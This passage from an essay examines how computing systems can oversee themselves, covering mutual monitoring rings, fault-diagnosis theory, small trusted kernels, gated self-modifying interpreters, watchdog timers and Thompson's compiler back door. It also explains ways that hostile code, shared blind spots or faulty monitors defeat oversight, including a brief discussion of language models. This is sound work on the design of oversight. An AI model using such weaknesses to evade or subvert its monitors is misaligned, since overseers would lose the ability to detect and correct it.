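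The anchor consists of judgments that people made before the search began, and it is only as good as those judgments. Zhang and colleagues point out that their paper-review score measures agreement with past decisions, which may have been wrong. An anchor may also provide little information about the cases that the system later produces.

Iacob and colleagues ran into this second problem. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted machine-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. To correct this, they added a reward for rejecting machine-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The search then produced a reviewer that accepted about 30 per cent of each kind and still agreed with 80 per cent of the human decisions.

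This treats the earlier acceptances as mistakes and equal acceptance rates as the right result. Equal rates are correct only if the two sets of papers are equally good. The new reviewer is still too lenient with the machine-written papers if they are worse, and too harsh if they are better. The past decisions cannot show how the two sets compare, because no human reviewer saw any of the machine-written papers.

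## Monitors that watch each other

The self-editing programs still depended on an evaluator that nothing inside them checked. In mutual monitoring, M checks M2 and M2 checks M, so both have a monitor and the endless chain in the four-claim argument becomes a loop. This gives up claim 3, that monitoring never runs in a circle. Catriona Kennedy and Aaron Sloman built a system of this kind to control a simulated vehicle. Engineers had studied the underlying problem decades earlier, asking whether a computer's parts could find the broken ones by testing each other.

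### A closed network instead of a stack

Artificial immune systems protect a computer by learning what its normal activity looks like and treating departures from it as intrusions. *Evolution of self-definition* (Kennedy, 1998) points out that this learned definition of "self" leaves out the algorithms that do the recognising, so a virus could disable them and the system would have no way to detect it. To avoid an endless series of higher-level monitors, the paper proposes a network of agents in which each one monitors and protects some of the others, and they do the same for it. The whole network is then the definition of self.

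Her later work applies the idea to the parts of a single agent, replacing a central meta-level that can't check itself independently. In a closed network, every meta-level has at least one other meta-level monitoring it. The simplest version for the warehouse robot has two monitors, M and M2, each of which reads the planner's trace and the other monitor's.

M2 has to observe P as well as M, because it can't evaluate M's behaviour without information about what P is doing. Sending no stop signal is correct if P is making progress and wrong if P is in a loop.

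The monitors also have to run at the same time. If P, M and M2 took turns, a fault that stopped P from handing over control would keep both monitors from running, much as M never ran in the 3-Lisp tower when the planner made no reflective call. Kennedy therefore requires that no level's execution depend on another level. Although the monitors work independently when monitoring, they have to coordinate repairs, because they could undo each other's work if both repaired P at once.

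### Roles instead of places

Nelson and Narens don't count either of their two heads of department as the other's meta-level. Kennedy accepts this symmetry but still uses the terms "meta-level" and "object level", treating them as roles that one component can play at the same time. M plays the meta-level role when it reads M2's trace, and the object-level role when M2 reads M's trace.

Comparing a trace with a learned pattern is the same job whichever component produced the trace, so the designer can have M check M2 with the code it already uses to check P. Reusing code also keeps the monitors simple, which matters because each must learn what the other looks like when it is working properly.

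### The Treasure experiments

The test took place in Treasure, a virtual world where an autonomous vehicle collects treasure while avoiding ditches and recharging its energy supply. The treasure gradually loses value, and the system "dies" if the value falls below a minimum.

The researchers injected faults into the software that controlled the vehicle. For example, a perception fault could stop the vehicle from detecting a nearby ditch. Other faults could disable or subvert the parts that detected and repaired failures.

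The control software consisted of agents, each with its own monitor and an identical copy of the object level. A monitor could read and change another agent's monitor directly, but not that agent's object level. Each agent was a set of rules that paired a condition with an action, such as "if energy is low, go and recharge". The rules formed modules for sensing, reasoning, acting and monitoring.

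A monitor could read a trace of the rules that had recently fired. Its model of normal activity was a set of firing patterns for different activities. It only compared the recent firings with the usual pattern for that kind of activity, without interpreting what the vehicle's reasoning was about.

A monitor diagnosed rules as having failed only when it detected an unusual pattern and the state of the world also became unexpectedly worse. It then immediately replaced those rules with a trusted backup.

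Training the monitors to recognise each other's normal behaviour presents a difficulty. A monitor's most important behaviour is its response to a fault, which it never shows when everything works. Kennedy therefore divided the training of two monitors into two learning phases and an operational phase:

1. In a protected environment, the vehicle deals with familiar situations. Both monitors watch the object level and build a model of its normal activity.
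2. Attacks now hit the object level but never the monitors. The monitors take turns. While M detects and repairs a fault, M2 reads M's trace and learns what M looks like at work. Then they change places.
3. Attacks can hit any component. Each monitor uses what it learned in phase 2 to detect failures in the other.

Phase 2 would help the warehouse robot. The earlier M2 only confirmed that M was running, so it missed the jump in M's threshold. Suppose M2 had instead observed M stopping P on the third repeat during training. After the jump, P loops, M's stopping rule doesn't fire when M2's model predicts that it should, and no boxes reach the packing station. M2 then replaces M with the backup, which restores the threshold of 3. M2 can do this without being given the correct threshold. But if P never looped during training, M2 would never have observed the stopping rule firing, and its model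 would not predict it.

*Autonomous Recovery from Hostile Code Insertion using Distributed Reflection* (Kennedy and Sloman, 2003) reports that its system could recover from certain kinds of hostile code that made it take wrong decisions, even when some of its self-monitoring components were disabled. A stack with a single monitor at the top could not recover if the hostile code disabled that monitor.

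Kennedy later extended the design to three monitors, which each watch the other two and decide by majority vote whether a component may act. Voting became part of a healthy monitor's behaviour, so the monitors had to learn to recognise it too. The method worked in what Kennedy calls a restricted artificial environment. She regards large real-world systems as a significant challenge, partly because their components would have to learn about each other in parallel instead of taking turns.

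Her 2008 account of the experiments gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Treasure is therefore good evidence that monitors can learn to repair each other, but it doesn't help a designer estimate how often they would fail to do so.

### What the experiments took on trust

This approach depends heavily on the protected training period. If an intruder or a programming mistake is already in the system during phase 1, the monitors learn its effects as part of the normal pattern. They would then miss the problem, because they detect only departures from the way the vehicle behaved during training.

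The monitors practise only on the object level, so the training also assumes that a monitor behaves much the same way when it repairs another monitor. If that assumption is wrong, M2 might mistake M's first legitimate repair of M2 for a malfunction. Kennedy thinks reusing the same code makes the assumption reasonable.

The backups also need to be correct. Suppose the bit has flipped in the stored copy of M instead of the running one. The error has no effect until M has an unrelated fault. M2 then detects that fault and installs the backup, which contains the wrong threshold of 4,099. Every later repair from that copy installs the same error.

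Requiring the world to get worse before a repair prevents the monitors from treating every unfamiliar pattern as a failure, but it also means that a fault can remain until it does some harm. For example, if P doesn't loop for a month, M can have the wrong threshold for that whole month.

Finally, all the agents ran in SimAgent, a software toolkit for building agents, so a bug in it could have affected every rule and every trace at once. Like Smith's level-shifting processor and Morgan's recorder, the toolkit lay outside the arrangement that was supposed to monitor everything.

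### Two monitors that accuse each other

Suppose monitors M and M2 each report that the other is broken. *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966) provides a model for working out what can be inferred from these reports. The model divides a computer into units that test each other, and each test ends in a pass or a fail. A healthy unit always gives the correct verdict, but a faulty unit may give either verdict, whatever the state of the unit it tests.

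If the engineers assume that at most one of the two monitors is faulty, the verdicts mean the following:

| M's verdict on M2 | M2's verdict on M | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Both healthy |
| Pass | Fail | M faulty |
| Fail | Pass | M2 faulty |
| Fail | Fail | One of them faulty, but no way to tell which |

In the second row, M2 cannot be the faulty monitor, because M would then be healthy and would have reported a fault in M2. So two monitors are enough when the broken one goes silent, as M does when its threshold jumps, because only the healthy monitor reports a fault.

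Two monitors are not enough to identify the faulty one when it can falsely report a fault in the other. If M is faulty, M2 correctly reports a fault in M, and M may report one in M2. If M2 is faulty, the same two reports can result. An attacker who had taken over M would have a reason to make it report a fault in M2.

The same deadlock can occur in larger groups. Suppose there are six monitors and three are faulty. The faulty three might pass each other and fail the healthy three, while the healthy three pass each other and fail the faulty three. The pattern of verdicts would be exactly the same if the two groups changed places. Preparata and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that a system of n units that must locate every faulty unit, when as many as t may be faulty, needs

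n ≥ 2t + 1

With at most three faulty monitors, adding a seventh breaks the tie. If every monitor tests every other, the four healthy ones all pass each other. When each monitor in a loop passes the next, either all of them are healthy or all are faulty, because a healthy monitor's verdict is correct, which means the next one is healthy too, and so on round the loop. These four can't all be faulty, so they are healthy, and their verdicts on the other three are reliable.

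### A ring of three

For one faulty monitor, the formula gives a minimum of three. They can form a ring in which A tests B, B tests C, and C tests A. The three tests have eight possible results:

| A on B | B on C | C on A | Diagnosis, if at most one is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | None faulty |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | A faulty |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | A faulty |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | B faulty |
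| Fail | Fail | Pass | B faulty |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | C faulty |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | C faulty |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Cannot occur |

Each faulty monitor appears in two rows because it could either pass or fail the monitor it checks. In the third row, for example, B passes C, C fails A, and A fails B. Because C passed, its verdict on A is reliable, so A is faulty and its verdict on B can be ignored. The general rule is to trust a failing verdict from a monitor that has itself passed.

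In the last row, all three tests return a fail, so the assumption of a single fault was wrong. If only one monitor were faulty, one of the two healthy monitors would have tested the other and passed it. At least two monitors are therefore faulty, but the results don't show which ones.

A ring with two faults doesn't always give this warning. Suppose B and C are faulty and A is healthy. A correctly fails B, B passes C, and C fails A. These results match the third row, so the diagnosis is that A, the only working monitor, is faulty. The robot would then replace A with a fresh copy, get the same results in the next round, and replace A again.

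If all three units are faulty, or an attacker controls all three, each can pass the next, and the results would then look like those of a healthy ring. Preparata and colleagues note that when every test in a ring passes, either no unit is faulty or every unit is. The diagnosis in the first row therefore depends on the assumption that at most one unit is faulty.

### Larger rings and fewer tests

A system needs enough monitors overall and enough testers for each one. Preparata and colleagues prove that locating up to t faulty units in a single round requires at least t other units to test each unit. Suppose up to two monitors may be faulty, but only A tests B. If A is faulty, the system has no reliable test of B.

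Suppose five monitors form a ring in which A tests B, B tests C, and so on until E tests A. E fails A, and every other monitor passes the one it tests. If at most two monitors are faulty, A must be faulty, but B may be too, since a faulty A could pass a faulty B, and a faulty B could pass C.

That may still be enough for the robot. It can replace A and run the tests again, and the new A will give a reliable verdict on B. Preparata and colleagues call this sequential diagnosis, because it needs to identify only one faulty unit at a time. It takes several rounds but can use far fewer tests. To find all the faults at once with the smallest possible group, each monitor can test the next t monitors round the circle. The table compares this with a simple ring in which each tests only its neighbour:

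| Faults allowed for | All faults in one round | One or more faults per round, simple ring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 monitors, 3 tests | 3 monitors, 3 tests |
| 2 | 5 monitors, 10 tests | 5 monitors, 5 tests |
| 3 | 7 monitors, 21 tests | 7 monitors, 7 tests |
| 4 | 9 monitors, 36 tests | 10 monitors, 10 tests |
| 6 | 13 monitors, 78 tests | 17 monitors, 17 tests |

The two minimum requirements, on the number of monitors and the number of testers for each, don't guarantee a diagnosis in one round. Suppose four monitors form two separate pairs, with A and B testing each other and C and D testing each other. This meets both requirements for a single fault, which are at least three monitors and at least one tester for each. Yet if A and B accuse each other, C and D can't settle the dispute, because neither tests A or B. Hakimi and Amin (1974) proved in *Characterization of Connection Assignment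 of Diagnosable Systems* that the two requirements are sufficient if no two monitors test each other. The ring of three satisfies that condition, so mutual monitoring can work better in a ring than in pairs.

### Failures that monitors share

The formula n ≥ 2t + 1 doesn't show how large t should be. The right value depends on how likely the monitors are to fail together, which depends on what they have in common.

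Common causes matter even when all the monitors work, because the monitors may share blind spots. Suppose M and M2 both monitor P, and each misses 10 per cent of P's faults. If the misses are independent, M2 misses one in ten of the faults that M misses, so only 1 per cent of all faults get past both.

Now suppose that a fifth of each monitor's misses have a common cause. For instance, both may miss any loop that varies by one turn. These shared misses make up 2 per cent of all P's faults. Each monitor also misses another 8 per cent for reasons of its own, and some of these will coincide by chance:

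missed by both = 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0264

The pair misses 2.64 per cent of the faults, more than two and a half times as many as the independent pair. (The sum is a close approximation. The separate misses all fall among the other 98 per cent of faults, which makes the exact figure about 2.65 per cent.) If more monitors have the same blind spot, the results are:

| Monitors | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if a fifth of misses are shared |
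|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |

Adding monitors cannot bring the last column below 2 per cent, because they all miss the loop that varies by one turn. Making the monitors less alike works better. If only a tenth of each monitor's misses were shared, two monitors would together miss 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09, or 1.81 per cent, which is already below that limit.

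Kennedy argues that if M2 used the same knowledge and methods as M, it would have no grounds for questioning M's conclusions. She suggests that one monitor could study which rules fired, while another compared snapshots of the agent's short-term memory to see how its beliefs and goals changed. A loop that looked normal in one record might look strange in the other.

But this conflicts with Kennedy's case for reusing code. Reuse makes the monitors easier to build and supports the assumption that a monitor behaves the same way whether it is repairing the object level or another monitor, but it also gives the monitors the same bugs. Kennedy expects the three-phase training to work with different kinds of model, but the Treasure monitors all used rule-firing patterns. Like small hand-written programs, language models that check each other may share errors.

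### Oscillation, deadlock and disagreement

Components that can repair each other can also interfere with each other. Minsky warned that two brains that watched each other too closely might become unstable. In the robot, M could change a setting in P, and M2 could treat the change as a fault and reverse it. If M then treated the reversal as a fault, the two monitors could keep undoing each other's changes, and P would never plan a route.

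Kennedy addresses this oscillation by letting the first monitor that decides on an action broadcast its decision, which blocks the others from acting. They can't evaluate the action until it has made some progress, so they can't reverse it immediately. The monitors may still reverse each other's decisions over a longer period. Kennedy accepts this as a risk in complex problems and points out that people also have false starts and change their minds.

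In a deadlock, components wait for each other forever. M might have exclusive access to P's settings while it waits for M2's trace, and M2 might be holding its trace until it can use P's settings. A deadlock can last only if nothing can take a resource away from the component that holds it. Kennedy's network doesn't meet this condition, because a monitor can interrupt another that holds a resource without making progress. This solution depends on the interrupting monitor being right, since a faulty one could interrupt a repair that was going well.

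Monitors may also disagree. M might trace a failure to one step of P's reasoning, while M2 rates that step as sound and traces the failure to another. Kennedy compares this to a person who suspects a mistake but also wonders whether the suspicion is mistaken. If there is time, the agent can explore both explanations.

When the robot has to act, it needs a single account of what went wrong. Kennedy suggests that one meta-level could collect the states of all the others and combine them. This resembles the central meta-level she set out to avoid, but the other meta-levels would monitor it and could interrupt it. Different meta-levels could also contribute successive parts of the account, so the job need not belong permanently to one component.

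Letting the first monitor act is dangerous if it contains hostile code, which could do serious damage before the others were free to respond. For this case, Kennedy turns to majority voting. With three monitors, two healthy ones can block a hostile one; with only two, the vote would tie. But two hostile monitors can also block a healthy one. Something also has to count the votes and enforce the result. If a single vote counter does this, its failure can disable the whole arrangement. If the monitors do it together, they need a way to agree that works even when one of them sends different votes to different monitors. Kennedy acknowledges that distributed agreement is not trivial.

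Like any monitoring, mutual monitoring takes computing time and can lead to mistaken interventions. The number of monitoring relations also grows quickly if every monitor watches every other. Three monitors have 6 such relations, and ten have 90. Kennedy proposes keeping only the useful ones and disabling a relation when enough meta-levels agree that it has been unproductive or harmful.

A connection between monitors should not be classed as unproductive just because it has found no faults. M2 may have found no fault in M for a year because M has had none. If the robot disabled that connection, M might have fewer than the t testers it needs, and the shortage would go unnoticed until M failed.

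### How many monitors can fail together

In a closed network, every monitor is monitored by another, so there is no unmonitored top layer. The network relies instead on the assumption that no more than t monitors are faulty at once. The monitors' verdicts can sometimes disprove this assumption, as when t is 1 and each monitor in a ring of three reports the next one faulty, but they can never prove it. A ring of faulty monitors can produce the same verdicts as a ring of healthy ones.

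The assumption may still be a good one. Suppose each of the three monitors is out of order 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Then two or more are out of order together about 0.03 per cent of the time, or less than three hours a year, compared with more than three and a half days a year for a single monitor.

Common causes make the ring less reliable too. If the power fault that disabled the stacked monitors also causes a tenth of each ring monitor's failures, the ring lacks a working majority about 0.12 per cent of the time, or roughly eleven hours a year. The power fault alone accounts for almost nine of those hours.

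The calculation is less reassuring against an attacker, who doesn't choose targets at random. If the three monitors run identical code, a method that subverts one will probably subvert the others. Engineers can make this harder by giving the monitors different code and separate power supplies, but they have to verify those differences themselves, because the monitors' verdicts on each other don't show what they have in common.

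## A small trusted checker at the top

Engineers who have to verify a monitor themselves have a good reason to keep it small. A trusted kernel is kept small for this reason, and people check it before the system runs instead of monitoring it afterwards.

### A gate that every request has to pass

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Some of them would write their own programs, and any of them might be working for an enemy. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device. The monitor looks up each request in a table. Each row stands for a user or program, each column for something it might use, and each entry lists the permitted uses, such as reading or writing.

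Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that does this:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can bypass it, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know whether it works correctly in every case.

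GCOS III, an operating system of the time, failed on all three counts. Testers had broken into it several times, most of it ran with the memory checks suspended, and it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Anderson did not think more break-in tests would solve the problem, because a team that fails to break in has shown only that it didn't find a flaw.

The warehouse robot's loop monitor, M, is small enough, but it fails the other two requirements. A bug in the planner, P, could overwrite M's threshold, and P could drive without M's approval. The engineers could replace M with a gate, G, between P and the wheels. P sends each route to G, which passes it on unless the same route has already come up three times without progress. G gets its progress data from a scanner at the packing station instead of from P, and keeps its threshold in memory that P cannot write to.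 If G crashes, the robot stands still, whereas when M crashed, P kept going as if M had approved the route.

### Checking an answer and finding one

G can be much simpler than P because checking a proposed answer is often easier than finding one. Someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 can try dividing it by each prime number in order, and will succeed on the 23rd, 83. Checking the answer 83 × 97 takes a single multiplication.

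Formal proofs work the same way. Each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. If ten moves are possible at every step, a program searching for a 20-step proof faces up to 10²⁰ sequences, but a checker has only 20 steps to examine. A correct checker rejects an invalid proof however it was found, so a bug in the search program can waste time but can't get an invalid proof accepted. Engineers can therefore use a large, unreliable program for the search and concentrate on verifying the checker.

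Checking saves more work for some claims than for others. G can follow a route once on the map to confirm that it avoids every aisle known to be blocked. To confirm that no shorter route exists, G would need further evidence from P or would have to repeat the planning.

### How a kernel protects theorems

Proof assistants, programs that help people construct formal proofs, rely on small checkers. Robin Milner's Stanford LCF, from 1972, stored whole proofs, which easily filled the computer's memory of little more than a megabyte. In its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner kept only the theorems and discarded their proof steps.

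Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, explains how the system could still prevent false theorems. Milner created a special data type for theorems. Its only predefined values were axioms, and only the rules of inference could produce new ones. For example, a search program can pass the theorems "A" and "if A then B" to the kernel, which returns the theorem "B". If the program passes "A" and "if C then D" instead, the kernel returns no theorem. If the program's code labels "D" a theorem without using the kernel, the programming language, ML, rejects the code. Paulson (2025), in *50 years of proof assistants*, reserves the term "LCF-style" for systems with this kind of protected kernel, which excludes Stanford LCF despite its name.

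Other proof assistants follow the de Bruijn criterion, which requires that a small independent program be able to check the complete, stored proof. A sceptic can write that program and then has to trust only it and the logic. An LCF kernel doesn't store the proof, and Paulson concedes that a sceptic therefore has to trust the kernel. If a memory fault corrupted the kernel while it was building a theorem, the only way to find out would be to build the theorem again.

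Both designs can fail if the checking code is wrong or the axioms contradict each other. In *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, Naskrecki describes the goal as concentrating trust in a small amount of code and rules, rather than eliminating the need for it.

### A change that passes and one that doesn't

Amin applies the LCF pattern to reflective towers, in which programs can change the interpreters that run them. A proposer suggests a change and supplies evidence for it. The proposer can be a person, a search procedure or a language model, and nobody has to trust it. A gate checks whether the evidence establishes what a policy requires.

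In her main example, the evidence is a proof, which the kernel of the Lean proof assistant can check. The policy requires the new rule to be a conservative extension of the old one, which means it must give the same result wherever the old rule gave one. It may differ only where the old rule failed.

The first item inside a pair of brackets in Lisp is normally the operation, so (+ 1 2) gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) fails because 2 is not an operation. Amin's example gives such expressions a meaning:

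1. A program at level 0 proposes a new rule for applying operations. If the first item is a number, the rule multiplies it by the others. In every other case, it falls back on the old rule.
2. The proposal comes with a proof that the two rules agree wherever the old one succeeded.
3. The gate between levels 0 and 1 consults its policy, and the kernel checks the proof.
4. Level 1 stores the new rule. From then on, (2 3 4) gives 24, and (+ 1 2) still gives 3.

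A second proposal would double every numeric result. This would change (+ 1 2) from 3 to 6, so the required proof does not exist and the gate refuses the change before it can take effect. Amin also published a simplified version of the tower under her username, namin, in *lean-emerald*, which includes a gate that accepts everything. With that gate, both changes go through:

| Expression | Original rule | With multiplication | With multiplication and doubling |
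|---|---|---|---|
| (+ 1 2) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (2 3 4) | fails | 24 | 48 |

With the gate that requires proofs, the results stay as they are in the middle column.

This gate requires much less than the Gödel machine, which has to prove that a rewrite is better than continuing to search. Proofs for Amin's gate should be easier to find, but they don't show that a change is useful. The gate can also preserve mistakes. If M's threshold is already 4,099, M outputs "no stop" for a count of 3. Resetting the threshold would change that output to "stop", so under a policy of conservative extension the gate would reject the repair.

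### Who can change the policy

The repair could get through only if somebody changed the policy. In Amin's tower, level 1 holds the policy for the gate between levels 0 and 1, and a program can change it only through the gate between levels 1 and 2. That gate's policy can change only through the next gate up, and so on. The tower has no highest policy, but every gate in the example relies on the same proof kernel, which stays outside the tower and everyone has to trust.

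The first policies also have to come from outside. For a related tower, namin's *lean-grey* proves that no program at any level can break conservative extension if the tower starts in a safe condition. In a safe condition, every policy in use, and every policy that programs can install, accepts only conservative changes, whatever rules are in force at the time. The guarantee can fail without this condition. In one counterexample, a level's policy accepts everything, and a program installs a rule that makes the built-in operations return 0.

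One of the project's tests has the same weakness. In it, a program replaces the initial policy, which rejects everything, with one that accepts everything, and then installs the multiplication rule. The result is harmless, but the new policy would also have accepted the rule that returns zeros. The project has not yet proved that no program in the tower can verify the safe condition for itself. This open problem is related to Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

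### A timer in place of a proof

The top component can be even simpler if it doesn't examine evidence. Some processors have a watchdog timer, which restarts the machine unless the software resets the timer at regular intervals. In *Exploring Autonomic Options in an Unified Fault Management Architecture through Reflex Reactions*, Sterritt, Gunning and colleagues describe this as a blunt but effective way to recover when software hangs.

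The robot's watchdog timer might count down from two seconds, with M resetting it every second. If M crashes, the robot restarts within two seconds. The timer has no model of planning that could be wrong, and engineers can test its circuit thoroughly. But it confirms only that M is running, so it would not detect the wrong threshold.

The engineers could make the reset depend on a test of M. Once a minute, a test circuit would give M a false trace in which a route repeats three times, and would disconnect M's stop signal from P while the test runs. The circuit would reset a second timer only if M sent the stop signal. With the wrong threshold, M would fail the test, and the robot would restart and reload the threshold from permanent memory. The test would therefore catch the fault that the plain watchdog missed. It would still miss any fault that the false trace didn't reveal, such as M's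 failure to recognise a loop that varies by one turn.

Sterritt and colleagues propose a different approach for telephone networks. The programs that manage the network already send each other a regular signal to show that they are running. The proposal would add a short summary of the network's health to this signal and send it more often when something goes wrong. Diagnosing a fault takes time, and in BT's network more than ten minutes could pass between a fault affecting customers and the fault being reported at the service level. The new signal would give an earlier, though perhaps imprecise, warning while diagnosis continued. But each program would supply its own summary, so one with a wrong threshold could mistakenly report that all was well.

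### Does the last trigger have to avoid reasoning?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that the final trigger must be an interrupt that does not involve reasoning. The argument is part of a larger case that language models trained to maximise a reward cannot be governed by norms. It has four steps:

1. Every finite system's processing will sometimes fail, so the system needs a monitor that can suspend it.
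2. If the monitor infers that the processing is compromised and ought to halt, it uses the same capacity that it is judging.
3. A compromised system cannot reliably diagnose itself, and checking the monitor would take a second monitor, then a third, and so on.
4. The trigger must therefore be a direct interrupt that stands outside the reasoning it stops.

Sarma compares this interrupt to the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot stove, and to a watchdog timer.

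The second step is false for many monitors. M doesn't use P's route planner to count repeats, and in a ring of three, each monitor's reasoning runs separately from the reasoning of the monitor it checks. Even when M read its own entries, it could detect that the threshold was wrong because its routine for comparing entries still worked. The step is more plausible for a language model that judges its own answer, because the same network produces both the answer and the judgment.

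It is also unclear what counts as reasoning. M compares a count with 3, and a watchdog compares a counter with zero. If comparisons this simple are not reasoning, M already meets Sarma's requirement, and it broke anyway. If they are reasoning, the watchdog doesn't meet the requirement either. An interrupt can also fail without reasoning. For example, a watchdog with a stuck counter never restarts anything, but it looks like a working watchdog until the software hangs. Engineers have grounds to trust a watchdog because they can test it thoroughly, and they could trust M on the same grounds.

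Sarma wants the trigger to respond to violations of norms, such as asserting something without enough evidence, and argues that no finite list of rules can capture these norms. But recognising that the evidence is too weak seems to require reasoning about it. According to the reply to a later objection, prediction, which is a form of inference, can explain how an alarm arises, while the special architecture lets the system act on the alarm unconditionally. If so, a faulty inference can prevent the alarm from arising, and the system still needs a way to check that inference.

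Sarma's argument does support a more limited rule for designers. A component should not be able to weigh an alarm meant to stop it against other goals and carry on. G satisfies this rule because P cannot drive without G's permission. Sarma would class G as external management rather than self-governance, but that doesn't affect whether G stops the robot.

### Compilers and hardware

Even a perfectly written kernel depends on the compiler that builds it. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" describes a compiler that secretly adds a back door to certain programs. It also adds the code that does this to new versions of itself, so the attack can survive even when the compiler's source code looks clean. If such a compiler built G, someone could read every line of G's source code and find nothing wrong, because the back door would exist only in the machine code.

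Security engineers already had a similar worry. Anderson had asked for proof that compilers contained no "trap-doors", or for an independent check of their output. David A. Wheeler later developed such a check, called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler from a different origin:

1. Use the second compiler to compile the source code of the suspect compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
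3. Compare the final machine code with the suspect compiler's own machine code, bit by bit.

The program from step 1 should do the same job as the suspect compiler, even though its machine code is different. Its output in step 2 should therefore be identical to what the suspect compiler produces from the same source. A match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, while any difference needs explaining. This works only if compiling the same source always gives the same result and the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick. A match doesn't show that the source code itself is harmless.

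Hardware faults can appear after all these checks. Anderson's model assumes hardware that works properly or tolerates faults. In an exchange with Makarius on a mailing list for the proof assistant Isabelle, Paulson reports that some mathematicians distrust computer proofs partly because cosmic rays might disturb the machine. He calls this extreme, but a single flipped bit disabled M, and a proof about M's code would not have prevented that.

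Redundancy helps here, and it works better with a verified kernel. The engineers could store G's threshold in three places and use the value found in at least two of them, so 3, 3 and 4,099 would still give 3. They could also run three copies of G on separate hardware and use the majority result. A proof that the code meets its specification removes many of the bugs that identical copies would share. The physical faults that remain are more likely to be independent if the copies don't share a power supply. The engineers would still need a simple, well-tested circuit to count the votes.

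### What the proof leaves out

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Paulson warns that if the definitions or the statement of a theorem are wrong, the proof means nothing. He considers this a bigger problem in engineering, where a formal definition can match the real world only imprecisely, than in mathematics, where the definitions usually come ready-made. He complains that people in computer security have often formalised systems in dubious ways that favoured the result they wanted.

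The engineers might prove that G never allows a fourth attempt at the same route without progress. If "same" means a step-for-step match, the proof is correct, but G still misses a loop in which the route varies by one turn between attempts.

A conservative extension can have a similar gap. Suppose the robot's software relies on errors to detect corrupted instructions. A fault turns the name of an operation into the number 2, and the program tries to run (2 3 4). Under the original rule, this fails and triggers a repair, but under the new rule it gives 24 and the robot carries on. The change satisfied the policy, which protects only successful results, yet it disabled one of the robot's monitors.

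Specifications are shorter than the proofs about them. In namin's *lean-emerald*, three files define the language, the evaluator and the gate in about 600 of the library's roughly 3,600 lines. Much of the rest is proof, which Lean's kernel can check, but people still have to decide whether the definitions and theorem statements express what they want. Paulson recommends writing proofs that people can read, partly because the reasoning may take an unexpected turn when a definition is wrong.

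Some requirements are hard to state formally. The warehouse manager may want the robot to be considerate towards the staff, but nobody can give G a complete definition of "considerate". G can enforce narrower rules, such as a speed limit whenever a sensor detects a person nearby. Amin's scheme also allows gates that require less than a proof, such as running a proposed change in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage. A sandbox test can catch a change that crashes the robot, but it might miss one that makes the robot block a doorway while people are waiting. The engineers would have to leave judgments about what is considerate to P, to a monitor too complex to verify in full, or to the staff.

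## Whether a system can oversee all of itself

Every design so far has left something that nothing inside the system checks, such as the recorder in Morgan's language or the proof kernel in Amin's tower. These gaps might be accidents of engineering, or they might be unavoidable in any system. The four-claim argument doesn't settle which, because monitors can be arranged in a ring so that each one has a monitor.

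People who consider the gap unavoidable usually cite theorems from logic and computability. The theorems are correct, but most of them don't rule out self-oversight.

### A program can contain its own text

One argument that a system cannot oversee all of itself is that it would need a complete description of itself. That description would be part of the system, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

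The mathematician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 that this is wrong. According to his recursion theorem, for any computable procedure F that takes a program's text and an input y, there is a program e that behaves as if F had received e's own text:

output of e on y = F(text of e, y)

If F counts the lines in a program, for example, then some program counts its own lines. An English sentence shows the trick:

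> Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction produces the same sentence. The quoted words serve once as an instruction and once as material to copy. The reader adds the quotation while copying, so the quoted words don't have to contain a quotation of themselves. The full text is therefore about twice as long as the quoted part, rather than infinitely long.

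The loop monitor M could use the same trick to rebuild its own text, which includes the line "threshold = 3", and compare it with the code in memory. If a bit flip changes the threshold in memory to 4,099, the two versions will differ and M will detect the fault in its own code.

But a fault in the comparing routine could hide the difference, just as a fault could when M read its own trace. M can also have the text without knowing what it will make the robot do.

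### A complete copy of one's own state

A program's text can stay fixed while the program runs, but its state (the contents of memory at a given moment) keeps changing. A self-model that tracked the whole state would run into a simple counting limit.

Suppose the robot's memory has n bits, and k of them hold its self-model. The memory can be in 2ⁿ states, but the model can be in only 2ᵏ. If k is smaller than n, some memory states must share a model state, with an average of 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ memory states per model state. If the memory has 1,000 bits and the model uses 900, each model state stands for about 10³⁰ memory states. If k equals n, the model fills the entire memory and leaves no room for a planner.

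Compression helps only if some states never occur. For example, if the engineers store three copies of the threshold that always agree, the model has to record it only once. But a fault can make the copies disagree, and the compressed model cannot represent this.

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved a more general result that doesn't depend on counting bits. An observer cannot distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they develop. The reason, as *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) summarises it, is that whatever the observer learns about the whole system must show up in the observer's own state. If two states of the whole leave the observer in the same state, the observer cannot tell them apart.

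Both results concern a complete picture at one moment. M could still read the memory one block at a time until it had covered every bit, including its own code. The first block might change before M reached the last, but a lasting fault would still be there when M next read that block.

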